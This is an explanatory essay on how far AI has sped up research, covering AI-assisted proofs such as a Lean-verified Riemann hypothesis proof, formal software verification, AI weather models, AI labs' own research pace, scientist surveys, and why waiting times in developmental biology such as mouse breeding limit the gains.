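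OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part above 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed about six weeks later. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

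Alpöge published the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. A referee reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all, while computers checked it in about one day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks, all finished without errors by 21 November. One of them used a second kernel, written independently by other programmers, to guard against a fault in Lean's own. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six different kernels accepted it the next day.

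### Proofs about software

Programmers usually test software by running it on sample inputs, which can't rule out failures on inputs nobody tried. A formal proof can cover every input, but until recently few projects had the resources to write one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

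For comparison, Anthropic cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. This comparison doesn't give a speed-up factor, because the proofs cover different things. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties, for example that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program with that guarantee can still give the wrong answer. Even so, proving such properties for 123 libraries in one project would previously have taken more labor than anyone could have funded.

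Someone also has to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying what the program should do and which assumptions about its surroundings are reasonable. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the argument, but it seems right. It also applies to mathematics. Four days after OpenAI's October release, nobody had confirmed that the statements in its Lean proofs matched the original problems. The match is easy to confirm for the 7/8 result, because its statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, but few programs have a specification that short.

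### Weather and other simulations

A computer can also check answers to some questions about the physical world, at least provisionally, by comparing them with a trusted simulation or archived measurements. Weather is the leading example. Conventional scientific programs solve the equations that govern a process such as the flow of air. An AI model instead learns the typical outcome from earlier simulations or observations and skips most of the calculation.

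*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* compiles 2,507 comparisons between methods from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. For each comparison, researchers tested two methods on the same task and data, and reported how well each performed and how much computing it used. The table shows the percentage of each outcome among comparisons where AI replaced another method.

| Outcome for AI | Against scientific computing, all years | Against scientific computing, 2020–2024 | Against traditional statistics, all years |
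|---|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 41.1 | 49.5 | 13.9 |
| Worse but cheaper | 44.8 | 34.8 | 2.8 |
| Better but more expensive | 6.7 | 9.2 | 59.6 |
| Worse and more expensive | 7.4 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

Compared with scientific computing, AI's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources. Where the papers gave figures, AI reduced the resources needed by a factor of about 614 on average and performed 26 per cent better. If running time fell by the same factor, a simulation that used to take a week would take about 16 minutes. But even in the most recent period, AI performed worse in 41 per cent of cases. One neural network estimated the properties of gravitational waves about 10,000 times as fast as the standard method, but the average error rose from 18 to 22 per cent. An astronomer who needs to know quickly where to point a telescope may accept the larger error, but one testing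 a theory of gravity may not.

AI did best in the Earth and space sciences, where it gave better results with less computation in 38.3 per cent of comparisons. The rate expected from the mix of methods it replaced was 26.2 per cent. In the physical modelling sciences, AI replaced almost the same mix of methods, but the share was only 21.7 per cent. The subject therefore matters as well as the old method, perhaps because neural networks are good at learning patterns that vary regularly over space and time, as weather does. The life sciences had the lowest share, 8 per cent. AI mostly replaces statistical methods there, and these already need little computation.

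These figures have gaps. Only about half of the comparisons give a number for cost, fields that seldom publish such comparisons are barely represented, and the papers predate the AI of 2026.

By Amdahl's law, an Earth science team that spends half of its time waiting for simulations can at most double its pace, even if each simulation needs only 1/614 as much computing, because the other half of its work takes as long as before. The savings mainly let scientists run more simulations. Forecasters can start hundreds of forecasts from slightly different conditions to see how far they diverge, or test many more versions of a model. The climate of 2060 is harder to predict than next week's weather, because a model can reproduce the past record well and still be wrong about conditions that the record doesn't contain.

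### What still slows these fields down

Checking a proof by computer takes little computing, but finding one may take a lot. The Fermat project used 6 billion tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. OpenAI says its 7/8 result did not come from the standard procedure behind the other October papers, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean it needed far more than the usual three hours of computing. The model also made no progress on more than 3,600 of the problems it tried. Some of those may be solvable with more computing, but a lab that uses chips for this can't also use them to train its models or serve customers.

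Human understanding is slower. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen steps that only the Lean code proves. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof had neither a complete human explanation nor recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for this problem too. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Amit Sahai remembers fellow students who gave up mathematics because others grasped new ideas so much faster. He expects all mathematicians to learn how that feels.

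By the definition of research speed used here, the Riemann hypothesis is settled whether or not anyone understands why it is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects that mathematicians who understood all the ideas in these results would find many new things to do with them, some practical. Progress will slow to the pace at which people can read if they have to do that work, but the delay may be short if AI can do it. Four other papers in the October release already cite the 7/8 result, and Claude helped cut the Riemann proof to less than 0.5% of its original length in five days.

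Good questions may run out as well. Tao (2026) warned in September that AI is using up a non-renewable supply of fruitful open problems. Anyone can invent new problems, such as working out some very distant digit of pi, but hardly any of them would teach mathematicians anything, so the long list on Left to Solve does little to answer the worry. In Jones's model, a shrinking supply of good problems would mean a φ below zero, and mathematics would lose part of its lead. But the supply could also grow, since a big theorem often opens up questions that nobody could have asked before. A few months of results aren't enough to show which will happen.

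### AI research as a test case

AI research should be among the fields that gain most, partly because the leading companies can use their best models before anyone else.

Yet Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and an internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

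In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). The two statements may be compatible. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab needs more help to keep the same pace, and AI could be providing it. AI's contribution may also have grown during the autumn. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index the company tracks over time.

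Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Code is an output, like papers or hypotheses, so a 45-fold increase doesn't necessarily mean the company is learning 45 times as fast.

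Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to measuring research speed. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, which is not ideal. Even at face value, the figure allows only a modest speed-up. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a factor of 1.35. The true factor could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or just as easily lower, because the work Claude leads does take time. But Claude's share grew quickly, and at 75 per cent the same calculation would allow a factor of 4.

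Computing power probably explains much of the difference from mathematics. Once a kernel has accepted a proof, the question is settled, but testing a new training method may take a long and expensive training run, because a method that works in a small model doesn't always work in a large one. An AI that proposes a hundred times as many methods is of limited help to a lab with only enough chips to test a few.

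## What has AI changed so far in laboratory science?

Laboratory scientists describe a similar shortage, of experiments instead of chips. The largest body of evidence on this is *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For the report, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and compiled an inventory of about 2,700 specialised AI models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins.

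The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Saving seven hours a week is useful, but the speed-up is modest. Someone who does 40 hours of work in 33 works about 1.2 times as fast. Of the scientists who save time, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours, the speed-up falls to about 1.15 times.

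Even that may overstate how much sooner a project ends, because hours of work don't include waiting time. If AI saves a biologist seven hours of writing while her mice are breeding, the pups are still born on the same day.

According to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the MIT and Google report, scientists put nearly 30 per cent of the time AI saves them into producing more research, about a fifth into experiments and data collection, and another fifth into harder questions. A fifth of the seven hours saved each week is 1.4 hours. In many disciplines scientists already spend nearly eight hours a week on experiments and data collection, so the extra time could raise their throughput by about a sixth, provided they have the equipment and materials.

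### Differences between fields

Scientists in the survey most often named experiments and data collection as the main limit on progress. Overall, 24 per cent did so, rising to 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering. This fits the idea that AI exposes physical bottlenecks, but about three-quarters of scientists see something else as their main constraint.

Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. In an interview with Gamble (2026) for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu, who co-led the study, explained that a mathematician or programmer checks an AI's output by reviewing a proof or code, whereas a biologist may have to test it in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles chemicals and living material. Part of this "verification tax" is therefore ordinary experimental work that the biologist would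 also have had to do for her own hypothesis.

The survey has several weaknesses. The team recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, and relied on the scientists' own estimates of the time they saved. Fifteen of the 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer, and both companies have an interest in large savings. The finding about bottlenecks is a little more credible because it is less flattering to AI, although Google DeepMind also invests in laboratories that could ease those bottlenecks.

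A backlog of ideas can grow quickly even while research speeds up a little. DeepTech gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory that used to have ten promising ideas a month and could test eight. With AI it has 100 ideas and can test ten, so its backlog grows by 90 ideas a month instead of two, yet it tests 25 per cent more ideas than before. A backlog can also fill with bad ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

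### What scientists use AI for

Records of AI use don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The table shows the sessions devoted to each of the three largest kinds of research work, using figures from PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs.

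| Kind of work | Share of research time, per cent | Share of Claude sessions, per cent | Share of Claude Code sessions, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0 | 32.0 | 17.6 |
| Data gathering | 28.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 |

Data gathering takes the most time of the three but accounts for the fewest Claude sessions. People use Claude less when the gathering is more physical, but use can be high for purely digital collection, such as pulling data from websites.

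The same pattern appears between fields. Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers, but their subject accounts for 32.7 per cent of Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine account for a smaller share of Claude sessions than of researchers. Computational biologists use Claude heavily, however, so the divide also exists within biology.

Anthropic's sample covers only personal accounts, and the company used a language model to sort the sessions. In a trial on invented conversations, the model assigned the right field 83 per cent of the time and the right task 69 per cent. Those errors matter less for broad categories. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar concentration in over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing alone made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

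We can't measure how much faster anyone's research has become from how much they use AI, because one good suggestion about which experiment to run could save more time than a hundred edited paragraphs. Individual cases are more informative about speed if we time the suggestion and the experiment separately.

### A decade of work and a two-day answer

The best-known case involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team took most of a decade to work out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Co-Scientist directs a group of smaller agents that propose, criticise, rank and try to improve hypotheses.

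Within two days, Google's AI returned five possible explanations. The top one was that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species, a hypothesis that Penadés's team had spent years trying to prove. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company confirmed that it did not.

Co-Scientist took two days and the team took most of a decade, but this difference of more than a thousand times doesn't measure how much AI sped up the research. Co-Scientist only proposed the explanation, while the team had also tested it. Without those tests, nobody would have known that the first of the five explanations was the right one.

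How much time an early hint would have saved depends on how long the team spent finding the explanation rather than proving it. Suppose the project took eight years, five to find the right explanation and three to prove it. If the team had had the explanation after two days, it would have needed about three years, a speed-up of 2.7 times. If finding the explanation took only one of the eight years, the speed-up would be about 1.1 times. Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years, which suggests the real case was closer to the first example.

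Another reason for caution is that Penadés already knew the answer when he described the problem, so he knew which facts mattered. A team at the start of such a project might ask a vaguer question and get a worse list of explanations. If the right one were fifth on the list and each took a year to test, the team would spend four years testing the others first.

### Choosing drugs for liver fibrosis

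Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates based on the literature and his decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. His team then tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells.

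The possible gain here comes from choosing better drugs to test, since the test on liver cells takes the same time however the drug is chosen. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model this kind of gain, in which a laboratory needs fewer tests if more of them succeed. If the laboratory had tested only Peltz's two picks, it would have found no drug that worked.

Five drugs is a small sample, however. If two of the five worked and the AI had chosen its three at random, it would still have had a 30 per cent chance of picking both. Google DeepMind also chose which cases to describe, and a company is unlikely to showcase cases in which its agent picked badly.

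The experiment showed that two drugs work in liver cells in a laboratory. Only trials in patients can show whether they help people with scarred livers. Doctors already know something about the safety of these existing drugs, which may shorten the route to a trial, but a slowly scarring liver won't respond to treatment any sooner.

### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Its researchers had asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use these enzymes as tools, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses.

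Biologists normally search large DNA databases with programs that look for features specified in advance. These programs miss unusual features nobody thought to specify, so experts still inspect the results by hand. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could take over that inspection, which people cannot keep up with as the databases grow.

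In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes a search that AI agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. The agents started from a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins, extracted about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

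One report described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent found a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to the enzyme's gene. Before reporting it, the agent counted the copies and checked known systems and published research for anything similar. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

People then did the laboratory work and found that the virus's host cell copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they do something important. But the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

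Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes AI agents that had "only high-level direction from our scientists". They completed their search in less than a day, but the main biological question remains open. Claude's part was nearly all computational work, and a very good example of it.

Whether the discovery was new is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. If he is right, the agents quickly found something that specialists already knew about, and the specialists had not made its function public either after years of study.

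Researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in *E. coli* in 1987, but no experiment showed that the system protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Little of that delay was waiting time in the sense used here, because bacteria and their viruses multiply within hours. For much of the period, few people were working on the repeats and nobody had a good idea of what to test. AI could greatly shorten that kind of delay, so the function of the new enzyme system may not stay unknown for long.

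Laboratory capacity could still become a problem. If the first round of tests on each of the 19 reports took a small team a month, one day of searching would give the team 19 months of work. The team could hire more people or drop the weaker candidates, and automated laboratories may eventually take over some of the tests.

Other biological questions have much longer built-in delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that some mouse models of disease give a first meaningful result only once the animals have aged. An AI that could explain a viral enzyme within weeks would still have to wait for the mice to age.

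### Twelve problems with quick tests

A string of AI results in mathematics led some biologists to ask for comparable targets in their own field. On 19 September 2026, Samuel Rodriques, of the AI research organisations Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, announced twelve "Millennium Problems for biology", a name that recalls the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. He called the list "the last reasonable eval for AI in biology". An eval is a test of what an AI system can do.

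Torres (2026), in *No. 027* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports that the organisers chose only problems whose answers a standard wet lab can check against an objective measurement within days to weeks. This is a sensible rule for a test, because if checking an answer took ten years, the AI that produced it would be long out of date before anyone learned whether it was right. A clear measurement also makes it harder to dispute whether a problem has been solved.

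The same rule excludes much of biology. It excludes a treatment meant to slow human ageing unless its designers accept an early marker, instead of longer life, as the measure of success. It also excludes the effects of a gene that show only in adult animals, the long-term safety of a drug, and the recovery of a forest after fire. Broad questions, such as how an embryo coordinates its growth, may instead be excluded because no single measurement would answer them.

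Progress on the twelve problems would therefore be a poor guide to the pace of biology as a whole. A laboratory can complete 26 successive rounds a year if each test takes two weeks, but fewer than five if each test takes one mouse generation of eleven weeks.

Even two weeks is slow compared with mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts in a day. So even if AI solved several of the twelve problems, biology could still advance much more slowly than mathematics has recently.

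### Do researchers move towards questions with more data?

So far, the gap between fields has come from AI speeding up researchers' existing work more in some fields than in others. It could also grow if researchers change what they work on. A doctoral student with four years of funding may well prefer a question she can answer from existing data to one that needs a new mouse colony, especially if AI makes the first kind much faster to answer.

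The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu, Li and Evans published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

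For science as a whole, AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues conclude that research using AI moves towards the areas with the most data, where it tends to automate established work instead of opening new fields.

The benefits to individuals are probably smaller than they look, because ambitious or well-funded scientists, who would publish more anyway, may be more likely to adopt AI. Much of the AI in the sample also predates today's agents, which can work with text and raw observations as well as tidy datasets. Agents could weaken the pull towards data-rich topics, or strengthen it if they make such work even easier.

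The Google and MIT survey gives some support to the idea that AI pulls scientists toward data-rich problems. Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, with plenty of data and clear ways to judge the results, DeepTech reports. Fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to take on risky, unexplored questions. Yet more than six in ten also said AI had broadened research agendas or made them more ambitious. Codreanu's explanation is that AI can broaden what a whole field considers by connecting research from distant areas, while individual scientists still pick the project that is easiest to finish.

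Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, including structural biology and materials science. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment. These successes may attract more people and money to those fields.

The range of topics can narrow because new work concentrates in popular areas, even if work elsewhere continues as before. This evidence therefore doesn't prove that questions with little data are losing researchers. Scientists also put some of their saved time into experiments, and AI companies have begun to open wet labs. Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for new open datasets, which would help most where data are scarce.

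For the slowest fields, however, even a small loss of people would matter. In the invented project with 30 months of waiting, unlimited AI made the work only 1.2 times as fast. If a field gained that much from AI but lost a sixth of its researchers to faster fields, it would produce no more than before, assuming output fell in proportion to the number of researchers.

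## Why is developmental biology slow, and which of its delays can AI remove?

Developmental biology, the study of how an organism forms from a single cell, is a slow field. To learn what a gene does in the embryo, researchers usually have to wait for animals with an altered gene to grow up and breed, and then for the embryos to develop. AI can do much of the work before and after these waits. To shorten the waits, researchers need an organism that develops faster, a substitute for the embryo, or a way to speed the embryo up.

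### How long the animals take

A fruit fly embryo becomes a larva within a day at 25 °C, according to *NAD+ supply and redox state limit developmental speed in the Drosophila eye*. Mammals take much longer. *Metabolic activities are not global modulators of developmental tempos*, from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, gives about 15 days from fertilisation to organ formation in mice and about 60 in humans. The other values in the table are rounded textbook figures, except for the mouse generation time of eleven weeks, which Coleman and colleagues reported.

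| Species | Fertilisation to hatching or birth | One generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 1 day | About 10 days |
| Zebrafish | 2 to 3 days | About 3 months |
| Mouse | About 3 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Human | About 9 months | 20 to 30 years |

Zebrafish embryos develop very quickly, but the fish take as long as mice to reach breeding age. Switching from mice to zebrafish therefore saves little time on a project that needs several generations.

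With CRISPR, a laboratory can edit a mouse gene in a fertilised egg and avoid most of the 28 months that Coleman and colleagues waited. The first animals often carry the edit in only some of their cells, so the laboratory usually breeds them to get offspring that carry it in every cell. Those two generations take about five months.

### The clock that paces the spine

The spine starts as pairs of tissue blocks called somites, which form one pair at a time from head to tail. A gene called HES7 (Hes7 in mice) sets the rhythm. A cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, cuts out stretches called introns, and uses the finished RNA to make a protein that switches the gene off. Once the cell has broken the protein down, the gene switches on again and the cycle repeats. Biologists call this the segmentation clock, and each cycle produces one more pair of somites.

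Harima, Takashima and colleagues, in *Accelerating the Tempo of the Segmentation Clock*, describe the loop with two equations, where p is the amount of protein and m the amount of messenger RNA:

dp/dt = a × m(t − Tp) − b × p

dm/dt = k / (1 + [p(t − Tm)/p₀]²) − c × m

In both equations, the first term is production and the second is breakdown. Tp is the time to make the protein from a message, and Tm is the time to make a finished message from the gene. Once the protein rises well above the threshold p₀, the cell makes hardly any new message. Because of the two delays, the protein overshoots the threshold before production stops, then falls well below it before production resumes. With values for mouse cells (a protein half-life of 20 minutes, a Tm of 29 minutes and a Tp of 8 minutes), the cycle repeats indefinitely. Longer delays or slower breakdown make each cycle longer.

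The segmentation clock, the cycle of gene activity that times the formation of an embryo's body segments, takes about two hours in mice and five in humans. *Tissue tectonics and the multi-scale regulation of developmental timing* notes that cells keep their species' pace even in a dish. The mother's body therefore can't set that pace.

### Slower chemistry in human cells

In *A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals* (2023), Lázaro, Costanzo and colleagues investigated what does set the pace. They grew clock cells from the stem cells of rabbits, cattle, rhinoceroses and marmosets, and compared their cycles with those measured earlier in mouse and human cells, which lasted 122 and 322 minutes respectively.

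The time each species takes from fertilisation to the completion of its organs predicted the period of its clock, although nobody has that figure for the rhinoceros. The length of pregnancy didn't predict the period, and neither did body size. The rhinoceros and cattle clocks had almost identical periods, 236 and 238 minutes, and the little marmoset had the slowest clock, at 388 minutes.

HES7's chemistry is slower in species with slower clocks. The clock's period is 2.5 times as long in marmosets as in rabbits, the HES7 protein's half-life is 1.9 times as long, and the delay caused by the gene's introns is 2.3 times as long. When mouse embryos carry the human version of the gene, their clocks still run at the mouse's pace, so the gene's sequence doesn't explain the difference.

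Mouse and human cells differ in how fast they break down many proteins, not just the product of this one gene. *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors* (Nakanoh, Stamataki and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,402 proteins in the cells that give rise to neurons. The typical protein lasted about 1.5 times as long in human cells as in mouse cells. This difference persisted in neurons that had stopped dividing, so faster cell division in mice doesn't fully explain it. Mouse cells also had more proteasomes, the complexes that break proteins down.

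Such comparisons can't prove that protein breakdown sets the pace, so the team also altered breakdown directly. When human cells made extra copies of a key proteasome part, more of them had become neurons after the same number of days. In mouse cells, the team destroyed a single protein that holds back the next step towards motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles, and that step came sooner.

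Motor neurons take two to three times as long to form in humans as in mice, and slower protein breakdown may not explain the whole gap. According to *Cross-species comparisons and in vitro models to study tempo in development*, a mathematical model can reproduce the gap if human proteins last twice as long as mouse proteins. Nakanoh and colleagues found that they last 1.5 times as long by one method and about 1.9 times by another. They also found that human cells produce proteins more slowly, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

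### Can researchers speed up an embryo?

Temperature changes the pace of development more evenly than anything else researchers have tried. *Metabolic activities are selective modulators for individual segmentation clock processes* (Matsuda, Lázaro and Ebisuya, 2025) reports that the zebrafish segmentation clock takes 55.4 minutes per cycle at 20 °C and 18.7 minutes at 30.8 °C. It also reports that cooling mouse cells from 37 to 30 °C lengthened their cycle from 152 to 330 minutes, almost exactly the length of the human cycle.

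Cooling only slows development. Most biochemical reactions go two to three times as fast for every 10 °C of warming. By that rule, warming mouse cells from 37 °C to 40 °C, the temperature of a high fever, would make them at most 1.4 times as fast.

Drugs that interfere with metabolism act less evenly. A drug that blocks the breakdown of sugar slowed the production and destruction of the Hes7 protein but did not change the intron delay. Another, which blocks cell respiration, lengthened only the intron delay. Combining them slowed all three steps, but prolonged exposure to such combinations often killed the cells.

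Researchers have also sped up the clock in human cells. Diaz-Cuadros, Miettinen and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic regulation of species-specific developmental rates*, did this by adding a bacterial enzyme that raises the ratio of NAD+ to NADH, two forms of a molecule that carries electrons in the cell. But the sugar-blocking drug also raised this ratio yet slowed the clock, so the ratio can't be the only control.

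Speeding up part of an embryo's development can change the animal's anatomy. Harima and colleagues gave mice a version of Hes7 with one intron instead of three, which shortened the segmentation clock's cycle from 126.6 to 115.4 minutes. In one of their two mouse lines, every animal had eight or nine neck vertebrae instead of seven. Vertebrae lower down the spine had fused. A version with no introns stopped the clock. *Delta-Notch signalling in segmentation* describes the effect of a slower clock in a zebrafish mutant. Its clock runs 6 per cent slow and its segments are longer than normal, although the fish looks healthy.

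These changes occur because the rest of the embryo keeps its old pace. The number and size of the somites depend on how fast the clock runs compared with how fast the body lengthens. Snakes have about 300 somites and mice 65, because the snake's clock is much faster relative to its growth, as *What does time mean in development?* explains. To study normal development in less time, researchers would have to speed up every process by the same factor. None of these experiments did that in a whole mammalian embryo.

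Matsuda and colleagues suspect that evolution adjusted each step separately, so speeding them all up equally may require many changes at once. AI could help search for the right combination, but each candidate would still need testing in living cells.

Speeding up development unevenly matters less when researchers only need the finished cells. *Rapid, efficient, and simple motor neuron differentiation from human pluripotent stem cells* reports that human motor neurons need about four weeks in a dish to mature, and that diseased neurons in one study took more than 100 days to show visible signs of disease. Even halving that time would help a laboratory testing drugs, provided the faster-maturing neurons develop the same disease.

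### One mouse study, month by month

A hypothetical British team finds a rare gene variant in a family with malformed vertebrae and suspects that it disturbs the segmentation clock. The idea is plausible because mutations in the clock gene HES7 cause such malformations. The team decides to put the variant into mice. In the table, the breeding times come from Coleman and colleagues, the licence period from British law, and the 17 weeks of peer review from the study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. The other durations are illustrative.

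| Months | Step | Kind of time | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read the literature and choose the gene | Thinking | Yes, greatly |
| 3 | Design the edit and write the licence application | Thinking | Yes, greatly |
| 4–5 | Government decides on the licence | Institutional | Not directly |
| 6 | Edit fertilised eggs and place them in foster mothers | Handling | Slightly, by avoiding failed edits |
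| 7–11 | Two generations are born and grow up | Waiting | No |
| 12 | Mate carriers and wait for embryos and newborns | Waiting | No |
| 13–14 | Film embryos and stain skeletons | Handling | Slightly |
| 15–16 | Track cells in the films and analyse the results | Thinking | Yes, greatly |
| 17–18 | Write the paper | Thinking | Yes, greatly |
| 19–22 | Peer review | Institutional | Perhaps, if journals change |

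The 22 months consist of seven months of thinking, three of handling, six of waiting and six of institutional delay. If AI made the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 15.7 months, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Making the thinking a hundred times as fast would raise the speed-up only to about 1.5 times. If the licence and the reviews also came instantly, the project would be 2.4 times as fast as now and take about nine months, six of them spent waiting.

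The schedule assumes that nothing goes wrong. A failed edit would add another pregnancy. If the altered animals die young, the team can't breed them with one another. Mice that lack Hes7 die shortly after birth, according to *Saturation mutagenesis defines novel mouse models of severe spine deformity*. For such a gene, the team has to keep mating carriers, and on average a quarter of each litter has two altered copies. If litters average eight, the team needs about six litters to get a dozen such embryos. If a reviewer asks to see the effect in adult mice, the newborns need another eight weeks to grow.

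AI may therefore help most in the first two months. Suppose the family carries two suspicious variants and the team tests the wrong one first. The team loses the nine months from editing the eggs to staining the skeletons, so the study takes 31 months. An AI that picked the right variant first, and also did the thinking a hundred times as fast, would cut the study to about 15 months, about half as long. The team could instead test both variants at once, if it had enough cages and staff.

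AI is also well suited to tracking cells, because a film of an embryo may show thousands of them moving and dividing, and a person following them by eye has to go frame by frame. But software can only analyse what the microscope recorded. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, points out that researchers can make only three or four proteins glow in a living cell before the colours blend. RNA sequencing measures thousands of genes at once, but it destroys the cell and takes several days. Plesa believes that measurement, rather than a lack of ideas, now holds back cell biology, and that no instrument yet exists for some of the most important experiments.

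### Flies and fish

Switching from mice to flies would cut the six months of waiting to about three weeks, which covers two fly generations and a day for the embryo to develop. The team could run several rounds of experiments in flies before the first mice were old enough to breed.

Flies would be no use for this question, though, because they have no spine and lay out their segments by a different mechanism. They are a better choice for studying processes they share with mammals, such as many of the signals that control what cells become.

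Zebrafish have a spine and a segmentation clock, and they form a pair of somites about every 30 minutes, compared with every two hours in mice. Their embryos are transparent and grow outside the mother, so researchers can film them from the start. But zebrafish don't save any breeding time over mice, and researchers can't use them to study how a placenta or a lung develops.

### Organoids and cells in a dish

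Many laboratories avoid breeding by growing organoids, small tissues made from stem cells. Even a flat layer of cells would help our team. Matsuda and colleagues turn human stem cells into clock cells in about six days. Once our team had stem cells with the variant, it could do the same, then watch four or five cycles a day to see whether the rhythm was too fast, too slow or missing.

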